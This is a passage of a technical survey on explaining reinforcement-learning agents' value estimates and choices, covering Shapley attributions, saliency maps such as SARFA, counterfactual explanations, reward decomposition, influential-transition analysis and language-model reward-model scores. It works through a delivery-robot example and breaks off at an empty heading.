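At the first junction, direction and distance each make the right turn more likely, but this doesn't affect the return because both routes are equally good. Each feature lowers the estimate by 0.25 because it shows that the car is at the junction farther from its destination. This is a sensible explanation of the estimate of 8, but it gives no reason for turning right. At the second junction, a car with no information would turn the wrong way half the time and average 4 points, so each feature adds 2.5 points to the return.

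Behaviour attributions also need care, because they can credit a feature the agent doesn't use. Beechey and colleagues describe a car that follows the arrows and ignores the distances, yet distance gets half the credit for the turn. This happens because the payoff is conditional and a sign that gives 10 miles always points right on this route. They also show that if the car turns at random when it can't see the arrow, direction gets the full 0.5 and distance gets 0.

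The gap between explaining the estimate and explaining the choice is widest in the noughts and crosses example. The agent plays X perfectly against an opponent that also plays perfectly, so every game ends in a draw and every state is worth 0. In one position, the agent must mark the bottom-centre square or lose. The prediction payoff is an average of zeros for every coalition, so all nine squares get an attribution of 0. These attributions are correct, since no square raises or lowers the estimate, but they don't explain why the agent played bottom-centre. The outcome attributions are largest for the opponent's two marks, which the agent has to see in order to block.

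An attribution for the estimate can also have the opposite sign from the one for the choice. In a small version of Mastermind, the hidden code has two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and receives the clue that one letter is right, which leaves AB and BA. This clue gets a large positive attribution for the agent's next guess and for its return, because the agent needs it to guess well. The clue's attribution for the estimate is large and negative, because a clue of 0 would have left only BB. It would be a mistake to read that negative attribution as a reason against the guess.

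A feature's contribution to the agent's behaviour can also differ from its contribution to the outcome. The 2023 version gives an example in a grid world, a simple problem in which the agent moves between squares, with the coordinates $x$ and $y$ as features. In one square, $x$ adds more than $y$ to the probability of the best move, but the two contribute equally to the return because $x$ also makes the worst move more likely.

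An explanation of the estimate sometimes does match the agent's choice. In a game with two dice, the agent can re-roll either die, both or neither. After each action the game ends with probability 0.5, and the agent scores a point if the total is then at least 10. The best policy keeps fives and sixes. With a 3 and a 6, the estimate is 0.67 against an average of 0.66, and the attributions are −0.22 for the 3 and +0.23 for the 6. In every state of the game, a die gets a negative attribution exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. This is probably because each feature in the game has an action that changes it, whereas the car has no comparable action for its distance from the destination.

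Outcome attributions come closest to showing what information is worth to the agent, but they take a lot of computation. Beechey and Şimşek point out that each pair of a state and a coalition is a separate learning problem, because each pair has its own policy $\mu_C$. Even the 8-feature version of Mastermind has 13,568 pairs. FastSVERL trains one value network for all of them, with the state and the coalition as extra inputs.

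They also used FastSVERL to explain one guess in the 36-feature version of Mastermind. The agent's recent guesses and clues, which are enough to narrow the code to rearrangements of the same four letters, had the most influence. A redundant early guess and the empty rows had almost none. This fits good strategy, but that is weak evidence that the attributions are right. In the 2023 work, Beechey and colleagues accidentally swapped the attributions of two features in a taxi game and published an interpretation of the result, which they have since corrected.

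### Explaining the difference between two actions

SVERL's behaviour calculation concerns the choice, but it doesn't compare the action with a particular alternative. The operator's question about the robot was why it delivers and does not wait. A direct way to answer is to attribute the difference between the two action values:

$$D(b, p) = Q(\text{deliver}) - Q(\text{wait}) = -1 - 2b + 4bp$$

The robot delivers when $D$ is positive. $D$ is −1 with an empty battery and a blocked path, and 1 with a full battery and a clear path, so the Shapley values divide a difference of 2. Measured from $(0,0)$, they are 0 for the battery and 2 for the path. The battery had the largest share of the estimate for delivering, but it has no share of that action's advantage over waiting.

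This is because, by the linearity axiom, the Shapley values of a difference are the differences of the Shapley values, provided both use the same reference. The attributions are $(6, 4)$ for delivering and $(6, 2)$ for waiting. A full battery adds 6 points to each estimate, so it contributes nothing to the difference between them.

It would be wrong to conclude that the battery doesn't matter to the choice. Its 0 is the average of two effects:

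$$\tfrac12\big[D(1,0) - D(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[D(1,1) - D(0,1)\big] = \tfrac12(-2) + \tfrac12(+2) = 0$$

Charging the battery moves the comparison 2 points towards waiting if the path is blocked, and 2 points towards delivering if it is clear. The robot's path is clear, so only the second effect applies, and it changes the robot's choice from waiting to delivering. With a flat battery and a clear path, delivering is worth 2 and waiting is worth 3, so the robot would wait.

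The battery receives credit if the payoff is instead 1 when the robot would deliver and 0 when it would wait, with unknown inputs again set to 0. The robot delivers only when both inputs are present, so each gets a Shapley value of one half. The attributions $(0, 2)$ divide the size of delivering's lead over waiting, while $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ divide credit for the choice to deliver. The second calculation is better for an operator who wants to know what the robot needs in order to deliver, and the first is better for finding out why delivering leads by a wide or narrow margin.

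The attributions here also depend on the reference. If the reference is the four corners, all equally likely, the average of $D$ is −1, and the attributions are 0.5 for the battery and 1.5 for the path.

Action values would also help with noughts and crosses. The position is worth 0 only because the agent will block. The blocking move is worth 0 and every other move is worth less. The difference between moves varies from one position to another, so attribution can divide it among the input features.

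Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on such differences, which they call counterfactual Shapley values. Their payoff is

$$u(C) = Q^C(s_C, a^*) - Q^C(s_C, a)$$

where $a^*$ is the best action and $a$ is an alternative. The values $Q^C$ come from a new agent, trained with only the features in $C$. Another version averages the difference over all the actions.

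Shi and colleagues run one test in a grid world with nine squares where the best move is always to the right, so a sensible explanation should favour the column over the row. The averaged version does this in every square, giving the column between 2.1 and 3.7 points and the row between −0.8 and 0.4. Ordinary Shapley values for the best action also favour the column in all nine squares, so the test does not show that Shi and colleagues' method was needed. They argue that ordinary Shapley values can wrongly give the row the larger share, but the figures they quote for the best action are those their results list for the second-best action.

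Their taxi example has a different problem. The passenger has reached the destination, so the best action is to drop them off. Of the four features, only the destination gets a positive attribution, which looks right, but the four attributions add up to about −1.5. If the payoff with no features is 0, as the paper describes, they should add up to the best action's average lead over the others, which can't be negative.

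Training new agents is also a doubtful way to explain an existing one. Beechey and colleagues considered and rejected it for SVERL. An agent that can't see some features may never settle on a policy, and because it solves a different problem, its choices need not resemble those the original agent would make with the same features hidden. Attributing the difference between the original model's outputs avoids this and, by linearity, only requires subtracting one output's attributions from the other's. Explaining differences is a sound idea, but the worked examples of Shi and colleagues give little support to their version, and they did not test it on users.

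### Saliency maps for one action

When an agent plays from the screen, each pixel is an input. The usual explanation is then a saliency map, a picture that highlights the regions on which an output depends most. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made separate maps for an agent's policy and its value estimate. Their method blurs a small patch of the current frame, runs the network again and measures the change:

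$$S_{\pi} = \tfrac12\,\big\|\pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I')\big\|^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac12\,\big(V(I) - V(I')\big)^2$$

where $I$ is the original input, $I'$ is the blurred one and $\pi_u$ is the list of scores that the network turns into action probabilities.

A single network produced both the policy and the value estimate, but the maps for the two generally highlighted very different regions. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. The trained agent's policy came to depend on the ball and the paddle, while its value estimate depended on the upper left corner, where a tunnel through the wall would let the ball score many points in a row. Someone who saw only the value map would have learned why the estimate was high, but not what determined the paddle's movements.

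The policy map combines the changes in all the actions' scores and squares them, so it shows that a region affects the policy but not which action the region favours.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of this in chess. In one position, White's best move is to put a bishop on b6, where it traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it lowers the value of every move, so the maps of Greydanus and colleagues highlight it. A method by Iyer and colleagues, which measures only the drop in the chosen move's value, highlights it too.

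Puri and colleagues proposed a method called SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), which looks for inputs that matter to one action in particular. It removes an input, which changes the state from $s$ to $s'$, and makes two measurements. For the chosen action $\hat a$, it first turns the action values into shares and records how far the chosen action's share falls:

$$P(s, \hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s, \hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s, a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s, \hat a) - P(s', \hat a)$$

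Removing White's queen lowers all the values by about the same amount, so the shares hardly move. SARFA then checks whether the removal changed how the other actions compare with one another. It calculates their shares without the chosen action, measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ), and combines the results:

$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

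The score $S$ is high only if the chosen action loses ground and the order among the others stays much the same.

For the robot, delivering has a share of 0.73. The share falls to 0.27 if the battery is flat and to 0.05 if the path is blocked. There is only one other action, so $K$ is 1, and the scores are 0.63 for the battery and 0.81 for the path. SARFA gives the battery a substantial score because it starts from the actual situation and does not measure the effect of charging the battery when the path is blocked.

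However, these scores depend on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten would not change any of the robot's decisions, but it would make both scores almost exactly 1, and the difference between the battery and the path would disappear.

Puri and colleagues tested SARFA on 40 chess players of good club strength, who tried to solve 15 puzzles with or without a saliency map for the correct move.

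| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

The paper describes the last of these maps as marginally better than none, but by its own figures, players solved fewer than half as many puzzles with it as with no map, and took longer. A poorly focused map can evidently be worse than no explanation. SARFA's advantage is encouraging, but a map of the pieces involved in the right move is also a hint. The players' success shows that the hints were good, but not that the players understood the engine.

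In another test, three strong players marked the pieces that mattered in each of 100 puzzles. SARFA scored a randomly chosen marked piece above a randomly chosen unmarked one about 92 percent of the time. This measures agreement with experts, and the pieces that matter to them may not be the ones that affected the engine's choice.

*Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) labels each input with the action it supports most. In a game where the agent collects food, SARFA and simple occlusion linked food to the west with moving west. Integrated gradients and two other gradient methods linked some pieces of food with moves that could not reach them. The comparison is based on viewing the maps for one state, so it is more an illustration than a test, but it suggests that a method can divide each action value correctly among the inputs and still give a confusing account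 of which action an input favours.

SARFA's maps leave out some reasons for a move. SARFA works by removing pieces, so it can't highlight an empty square, even though a chess move is often possible only because a line is open. It also removes only one piece at a time, so, like occlusion, it assigns no importance to either of two pieces that could each protect the bishop alone.

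## What can be learned from counterfactuals, reward components and training data?

The robot would wait instead of delivering if its battery were flat. An operator may also want to know how much charge it could have lost before its choice changed, and can calculate this from delivering's lead over waiting, $D = -1 - 2b + 4bp$. With a clear path the lead is $2b - 1$, so the robot waits once its charge falls below 0.5. With a full battery the lead is $4p - 3$, so it waits once the clearness of the path falls below 0.75.

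A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the choice. The same approach works for an estimate. For example, the estimated value of delivering would have been 8 instead of 10 if the battery had been three-quarters full.

### The smallest change that alters the result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and is told that they would have got it with an income of £45,000. The applicant learns what would have had to be different without needing to understand how the model works.

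To find such a change, a computer keeps the model fixed and searches over inputs:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the actual input, $x'$ the altered input, $y'$ the desired output and $d$ a measure of distance. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving away from the actual input. The computer finds the best $x'$ for one value of $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and searches again until the output is close enough to $y'$.

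For the robot, $f$ can be the lead $D$ and the target can be 0, a tie between the two actions. If the distance is the sum of the two changes, $\lambda = 1$ gives a path clearness of 0.781 and a lead of 0.125. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 gives a path clearness of 0.753 and a lead of 0.0125. As $\lambda$ increases, path clearness approaches 0.75 and the battery stays at full charge.

The nearest counterfactual can depend on how distance is measured. With straight-line distance, the nearest tie changes both inputs a little, to a charge of 0.93 and a path clearness of 0.77. Wachter and colleagues prefer the sum because it tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which makes the explanation easier to follow. They also divide each change by the input's median absolute deviation, which measures how much the input typically varies in the data. Suppose this is 0.3 for the battery and 0.1 for the path. Losing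 half the charge then counts as $0.5/0.3 \approx 1.7$ and the change to the path as $0.25/0.1 = 2.5$, so the nearest counterfactual is now the one that changes the charge. For reasons like this, Wachter and colleagues suggest that several counterfactuals may be more helpful than the single closest one.

The battery is decisive in this case, since losing a little more than half its charge would change the choice. This is consistent with its Shapley share of 0 in delivering's lead, because the counterfactual keeps the path clear, as it actually is, while the Shapley share also averages over the case where the path is blocked.

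A counterfactual can also hide an input's importance, because it describes only one way of changing the result, and an input it leaves unchanged may be just as important. An operator who hears only that the robot would have waited if path clearness had been 0.74 might conclude that the battery didn't matter, even if it did.

### Impossible and unreachable changes

The search can also return inputs that make no sense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their entrance exam score. For each of five students, they searched for changes to these inputs that would have given an average prediction. The data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the first search proposed values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search changed the other inputs to compensate, and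 one student with a grade average of 3.7 would have needed an average of −1.6.

Scaling the distance by each input's typical variation solved the problem with the grades. The counterfactuals now changed the exam score instead of the grade average, and for both black students they also changed race. The prediction for one of them would have been average if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 on the exam instead of 28. This is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students didn't change race, but as Wachter and colleagues point out, that is no evidence that race was irrelevant to the predictions for those students.

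Even if a counterfactual uses a possible value, there may be no way to bring that value about. Another of Wachter and colleagues' networks scored the risk of diabetes, and in one counterfactual a woman's score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a test had been 154.3. A patient can't set her insulin level directly, and whatever changed it would probably change her other measurements too. The search for counterfactuals ignores those other changes because it treats the inputs as independent. Wachter and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build, and that a person checking a record for mistakes needs to know what one wrong entry would have changed. Their defence is good for checking whether the data were right but poor for deciding what to do next.

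For an agent that acts over time, *RACCER* (2023) notes that two states can have similar features and still be many actions apart. It measures *reachability* by the number of actions needed to get from the actual state to the counterfactual one, and it favours states that the agent is likely to reach under its own policy. A delivery robot at 45 percent charge differs from a fully charged one in a single feature, but the fully charged robot might have to drive for hours before its charge fell that low. If it always recharges at 60 percent, its charge will never reach 45 percent. An operator could then ignore the threshold of 0.5, though an engineer might still want to know about it in case a charger fails.

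When an agent's input is a game screen, changing pixels one at a time would rarely produce a screen from the game. According to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the first method for such agents used a generative network to draw realistic altered screens, and few other methods existed at the time. Another approach changes the agent's actions. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on work that searches for a better outcome by changing at most a fixed number of actions in a sequence. This shows what the agent could have done differently, but it requires a way to work out where the other actions would have led.

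The basic search needs much less. It requires only a model that somebody can run on invented inputs and a sensible measure of distance.

### Separating the kinds of reward

An estimate also depends on what the designer chose to reward, and neither attributions nor counterfactuals show this. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a racing agent that swerves. The value estimated for swerving doesn't show whether the agent did it to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle.

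Reward decomposition keeps such reasons apart. The designer writes the reward as a sum of named terms, and the agent learns a separate value $Q_c$ for each term $c$. The action value is their total:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose the delivery robot earns income and pays penalties for accidents, with these estimates:

| Action | Income | Risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 13 | −3 | 10 |
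| Wait | 10 | −1 | 9 |
| Difference | +3 | −2 | +1 |

The robot delivers because 3 points of extra income outweigh 2 points of extra risk. An operator who sees this trade-off can disagree with it. If accidents ought to count twice as much, waiting would score 8 and delivering 7, provided the robot's later behaviour stayed the same.

With many kinds of reward, the list of differences becomes hard to read. (The reward for an agent that played the video game Dota 2 had more than ten terms.) Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, a short list of reasons that is enough to establish which action is better. Write $\Delta_c$ for the difference between the two actions in component $c$, and $d$ for the total size of the negative differences. The positive part of the explanation is the smallest set of components whose advantages add up to more than $d$:

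$$\mathrm{MSX}^+ = \arg\min_{M} |M| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d$$

The negative part shows why the positive part needs all its members. Let $v$ be the sum of the advantages in $\mathrm{MSX}^+$ without the smallest one. Then

$$\mathrm{MSX}^- = \arg\min_{M} |M| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \in M} (-\Delta_c) > v$$

Suppose the robot's income and risk break down further, and delivering differs from waiting by +2 in delivery fees, +1.5 in punctuality bonuses, −0.5 in electricity, −2.2 in collisions and +0.2 in theft. The disadvantages total 2.7. The fees alone don't outweigh them, but the fees and bonuses together come to 3.5, so these two form the positive part of the explanation. Without the bonuses, 2 points would remain, and the collision risk of 2.2 exceeds that by itself, so it forms the negative part. The explanation is that fees and punctuality bonuses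 together justify the risk of a collision, but fees alone would not. It leaves out electricity and theft.

### Learning the components correctly

The components are only useful if they describe the same future behaviour. In the method of Juozapaitis and colleagues, every component learns from the action that is best overall:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\big(r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a^{+}) - Q_c(s,a)\big), \qquad a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s', a')$$

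They proved that when the agent keeps its values in a table, the components converge to the correct values for the best policy.

An earlier method called HRA estimated each component's value as if future actions were chosen to maximise that component alone. For the delivery robot, the income estimate would then be based on delivering as much as possible, and the risk estimate on staying parked. The total would combine the income from delivering with the low risk of staying parked, which the robot can't achieve together.

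Something similar happened in a grid world with gold and treasure, where Juozapaitis and colleagues could calculate the exact values. The HRA agent stopped directly below the treasure and pushed against a wall until the episode ended, collecting neither the treasure nor the remaining gold. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode. For every other move, the gold component's estimate included gold that the agent could still collect, and the treasure component's estimate included almost the full value of the treasure. The components from the corrected method were close to the exact values.

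Decomposition was also useful in a simulated Moon landing. The reward included a bonus for landing, penalties for crashing and using fuel, and several *shaping rewards*, which are extra terms that guide learning, such as one for getting closer to the landing pad. Near the ground, the agent's choices depended almost entirely on the shaping rewards for speed and distance, although one would expect them to depend mainly on avoiding a crash. The agent landed safely, so this doesn't make its choices wrong, but its designers would want to know that the terms they cared about hardly affected them.

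The HRA version was more obviously wrong, since it gave large positive values to penalties that could only be negative. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the training software, which could produce small positive values early in training that later updates amplified. Someone looking only at the total would probably have missed the error.

Reward decomposition shows which kinds of reward make one action better than another. It assumes that the reward is a sum of meaningful terms and that the agent receives them separately during training. It doesn't show which features of the situation made the estimated risk 3 points, but attribution can be applied to each component. By linearity, the Shapley values for income and risk add up to those for the whole estimate if they all use the same reference.

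### When the reward is due

Two actions can also promise the same kinds of reward at different times. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, describe a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, flying up has a value of 3.26 and flying down has a value of 3.52. The values by time step are:

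| Route | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes collect 4 points. Flying down has the higher value only because the coins come sooner.

Towers and colleagues change the agent's network so that it outputs a list of expected rewards instead of a single number. The list has one entry for each of the next $N$ steps and a last entry for all later steps. They prove that the entries add up to the ordinary action value. Each entry can also stand for several steps, so that a list of the same length covers a longer period.

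They applied this to agents that play Atari games, looking 40 steps ahead. In one Space Invaders position, the agent expected a reward about every 8 or 9 steps. The first two predictions were sharp peaks, while the later ones were spread over several steps, which makes sense because the timing of later shots is less certain. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent expected similar rewards from firing and from doing nothing, with the reward for doing nothing expected slightly later. The two lists of expected rewards then converged, which suggests that the agent would have fired a moment later. A small gap between two action values can therefore reflect only a short delay in reward.

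The list also makes saliency maps more specific. In Breakout, the ball mattered most for the reward one step ahead, and the bricks mattered more for the reward 40 steps ahead.

Expected rewards can still be hard to interpret, since an expected reward of 1 could mean a certain reward of 1 or a one-in-ten chance of 10. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, predict the probability of particular events instead. In their example, a taxi must collect a passenger without running out of fuel, in traffic that sometimes delays it. With 10 units of fuel, it will probably collect the passenger after 4 or 5 steps and finish the trip after 9 or 10. With 9 units, it will probably refuel first and collect the passenger from step 18 onwards. Like a counterfactual, the comparison shows where the policy switches plans, but it also shows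 what the plans are.

In another state, the taxi's best move was south, even though that gave it a probability of about 0.5 of running out of fuel at step 6. The alternative, east, carried a similar risk and took longer. A single action value would have shown only that south was better. Someone responsible for the taxi might want to avoid that state entirely.

Ruggeri and colleagues learn these probabilities by training a separate predictor for each event. Each one estimates the discounted total up to each time step, and subtracting one total from the next gives the contribution of a single step. The predictors can learn from exploratory driving, so they also cover actions that the taxi's policy wouldn't choose.

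Ruggeri and colleagues checked the predictions against exact calculations and concluded that the explanations are reliable. The mean squared errors were tiny, at most about 0.0006. But the largest error in the probability of failure was about 0.17 for the actions the policy chose and 0.34 for the others. For the probability of moving, it was 0.28 and 0.78. Explaining why the taxi went south and not east requires accurate predictions for both actions, so the larger errors for actions the policy did not choose can make such comparisons unreliable.

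If each reward is between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is $\gamma$, an explanation that stops after $H$ steps can omit up to $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ points. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 40$, that is 67 points, when the highest possible value is 100. Towers and colleagues keep the remainder as the last entry in the list, so a reader can at least see how large it is.

### Explaining an agent without retraining it

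No method can recover the parts of a value estimate from the number alone. An estimate of 10 could be 13 − 3 or 11 − 1, and it could come from one large reward or many small ones. The methods therefore need new training or a simulator, and only some of them still explain the original agent.

Reward decomposition as Juozapaitis and colleagues practise it trains a new agent from the start, so it isn't strictly post-hoc. Nor is the method of Towers and colleagues, although it can begin with an existing agent and train a modified copy to imitate it. In their tests, the copies scored slightly higher than the originals:

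| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

Training ran only about 10 percent slower than for an ordinary agent and took around 7 hours on one graphics processor. The copies' action values were close to the originals', so an operator could reasonably replace the old agent with the copy and explain the copy instead. Keeping the old agent and relying on the copy's explanations would be riskier, because similar action values don't guarantee that both agents make the same choice in a particular case.

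The method of Ruggeri and colleagues trains only the predictors and leaves the original policy unchanged. Another option is to run the policy in a simulator and record the rewards, which needs no training.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator and lets users ask questions in ordinary language. It is designed for engineers who may not know which explanation method suits their question. A language model instructed to act as coordinator chooses between a version of SHAP for the agent's action, a breakdown of future reward by kind and time, and simulated counterfactuals. Other language models write any code the chosen tool needs, check it, correct errors and explain the resulting charts.

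The counterfactuals can change more than a single action. A user can ask what would happen if the agent acted more cautiously, and the system smooths out the agent's actions. A user can also ask for a comparison with a completely different controller, such as a simple on-off switch, which the system then programs. Kim and colleagues tried this on a simulated set of four connected water tanks with two pumps. The level in one tank at first moved away from its target, and they asked what the opposite behaviour would have done. The opposite behaviour eased the problem in that tank but worsened a similar one in another tank, and overall control was worse.

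With GPT-4.1 and a few worked examples in its instructions, the coordinator chose the right tool for 97.5 percent of 90 test questions. The smallest model Kim and colleagues tried managed 85 percent without examples. Most mistakes were on requests, such as keeping the same action, that more than one tool could have handled. Adding the language model that corrects errors also reduced failed attempts to program a new controller. These results show that the system can usually find and run the right tool. There is much less evidence that its explanations are good, because Kim and colleagues judged them by discussing examples from the one simulated system and didn't test them on users.

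Another limitation of predictors and simulators is that their parts add up to the return the policy is likely to earn, which may differ from the agent's own estimate. Suppose the robot's estimate for delivering is 10 but the true expected return is 6. An accurate simulator would divide up the 6. The gap would show that the estimate was wrong, which is useful, but the breakdown wouldn't explain how the network arrived at 10.

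### Tracing an estimate to the records behind it

If an estimate is wrong, the data may be the cause. In *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020) developed a way to find the records that most affect an estimate. They had hospitals in mind, where researchers can't simply try out a new treatment policy on patients, so they estimate its value from records of what doctors did. Each record, called a transition, consists of a patient's state, the treatment, the reward and the next state.

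The influence of transition $j$ on the value estimate for case $i$ is the change in the estimate when that transition is missing from the data:

$$I_{i,j} = \hat q_{-j}(x_i, a_i) - \hat q(x_i, a_i)$$

Averaging this over patients' starting states gives the transition's influence on the estimated value of the whole policy. Gottesman and colleagues flag any transition that changes this estimate by more than 5 percent.

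Refitting the model without each record in turn would take far too long for a large dataset, so they derived exact shortcuts for two simple kinds of model. One is a linear function. The other estimates the value of a case by averaging over similar recorded cases, its neighbours. If case $i$ has $N_i$ neighbours and $j$ is one of them, removing $j$ directly changes the estimate by

$$\frac{\hat q_i - (r_j + \gamma\, \hat q'_j)}{N_i - 1}$$

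where $r_j$ is the reward in transition $j$ and $\hat q'_j$ is the estimated value of what follows. For example, the robot's estimate of 10 might be the average of five similar deliveries worth 6, 7, 8, 9 and 20. Removing the last one changes it by $(10 - 20)/4 = -2.5$, to 7.5. One unusual delivery therefore accounts for a quarter of the estimate. Without it, delivering would have a lower value than waiting.

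A transition also has indirect effects, because a change in one state's value passes back to the states that lead to it. The full calculation adds up these effects. Transitions tend to have the most influence when they have few neighbours and lead to unusually high or low rewards.

Gottesman and colleagues first tested the method on a simulator of tumour growth, where they knew the true value of the treatment policy.

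| Situation | Error in the estimate | What the method flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of data | Less than 1% | Nothing |
| Too little data | 38% | A sequence that ended where nobody had tried the recommended treatment |
| Some randomness in patients' responses | 8% | Transitions typical of the treatment |
| More randomness | 23% | Patients with extreme responses |

In the second situation, the researchers can reject the estimate without asking anyone, because the data don't show what the policy would do next. The last two situations need a doctor to judge whether the flagged patients are typical.

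The method was then applied to real intensive-care records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The policy recommended whatever treatment had been most common among the 50 most similar cases. The evaluation data contained 6,863 transitions from 346 patient records, and the method flagged 6 of those transitions, few enough for an intensive-care doctor to examine.

One flagged transition had an influence of 29 percent. The patient's blood pressure had dropped sharply, but nobody had treated it. The doctor saw that the patient was alert, with normal urine output and stable blood pressure before and after, and concluded that the low reading was either a measurement error or a brief, unimportant dip. In another flagged transition, a patient suddenly got worse but seemed to receive treatment only at the next time step. The doctor attributed this to an error in the recorded time. After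 Gottesman and colleagues corrected the two records, neither transition was influential enough to flag.

The doctor learned something about the records that would have been hard to learn from an attribution. Attributing the estimate to blood pressure could have been accurate even though one of the readings behind the estimate was wrong. But the study couldn't show that the corrected estimate was closer to the truth, because nobody knew the policy's true value for these patients.

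The method shows which past experience the estimate depends on, and it requires access to that experience. The exact formulas apply only to the simpler models, so a deep network would need an approximation. Different estimators of a policy's value can depend on different records. When Gottesman and colleagues applied three other estimators to the same tumour data, the list of most influential patients was different for each.

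An estimate without influential transitions can still be wrong. If every blood-pressure monitor in a hospital read 10 points too low, no single record would stand out. Removing one transition at a time can also miss an error that appears in two transitions, because the estimate barely changes when only one of them is removed.

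## How are the scores of language-model reward models explained?

A reward model's scores are meaningful only relative to one another, and strictly only among responses to the same prompt. The reason lies in how developers train the model. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the usual training loss, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

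where $\sigma$ turns a lead in score into a predicted probability of preference. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, and training raises its score relative to the other.

Now suppose another model adds a constant $c(x)$ to every score, and the constant can be different for each prompt. The difference between two responses to one prompt is then

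$$\big[r(x,y^+) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y^-) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$$

The constant cancels, so both models have the same loss on every comparison and rank the responses to each prompt in the same order. So if an answer about cooking scores 5 and an answer about tax scores 2, the cooking answer isn't necessarily better.

An explanation that divides a single score among the words of the prompt and response also divides up $c(x)$, which the training comparisons don't determine. Explaining the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt avoids this problem, because $c(x)$ cancels. This difference corresponds to the robot's lead for delivering over waiting.

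In practice the constants are not random. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used each of six reward models to pick the best 30 percent of responses from a pool covering 378 prompts. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the model's average score for other responses to the same prompt. This left every within-prompt ranking unchanged, but the selected responses became less helpful for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. For the three models trained on preference pairs, the drop was at least 0.15 points. Their scores evidently carried some information about which prompts had good responses, even though the training loss doesn't require it. That information is useful for filtering a dataset, but it doesn't give any single score a fixed meaning.

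### Rewriting a response

One way to explain a reward model's preference between two responses is to change one of them and see whether the preference flips. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to make the changes, because deleting words at random would produce broken sentences. For each of 15 predefined attributes, such as harmlessness, clarity and verbosity, GPT-4o finds the relevant words and then uses them to guide its edits, making the higher-scoring response worse on that attribute or the lower-scoring one better.

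The reward model then scores the rewrite. If a worsened version of the preferred response scores below the other response, the rewrite is a counterfactual. If it still scores higher, the rewrite is a *semifactual*.

The method found at least one flip in each direction for 69 percent of comparisons in a harmlessness dataset, 80 percent in a helpfulness dataset, and 33 percent in a dataset with much longer responses. Two simpler rewriting methods never did so for more than 26 percent of comparisons.

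The explanations can distinguish reward models that prefer the same response for different reasons. In one example, a user asks about the owner of a phone number, and two models both prefer the response that withholds private information. Rewriting the response to alter its tone, relevance or assertiveness changed the first model's preference. Among the rewrites that lowered the second model's score most, only those that altered sensitivity or informativeness changed its preference. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model had a more trustworthy basis for its choice. This is plausible because the models share an architecture and only the second was trained on the harmlessness data, but it rests on one selected example.

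The method also exposed a fault in the second model. When a user asked about betting on dog fights, the model rightly scored a response that avoided the question above the other response, but it gave the avoiding response an even higher score after GPT-4o made it disrespectful. Jiang and colleagues saw similar behaviour in two larger reward models.

### Rewriting twice

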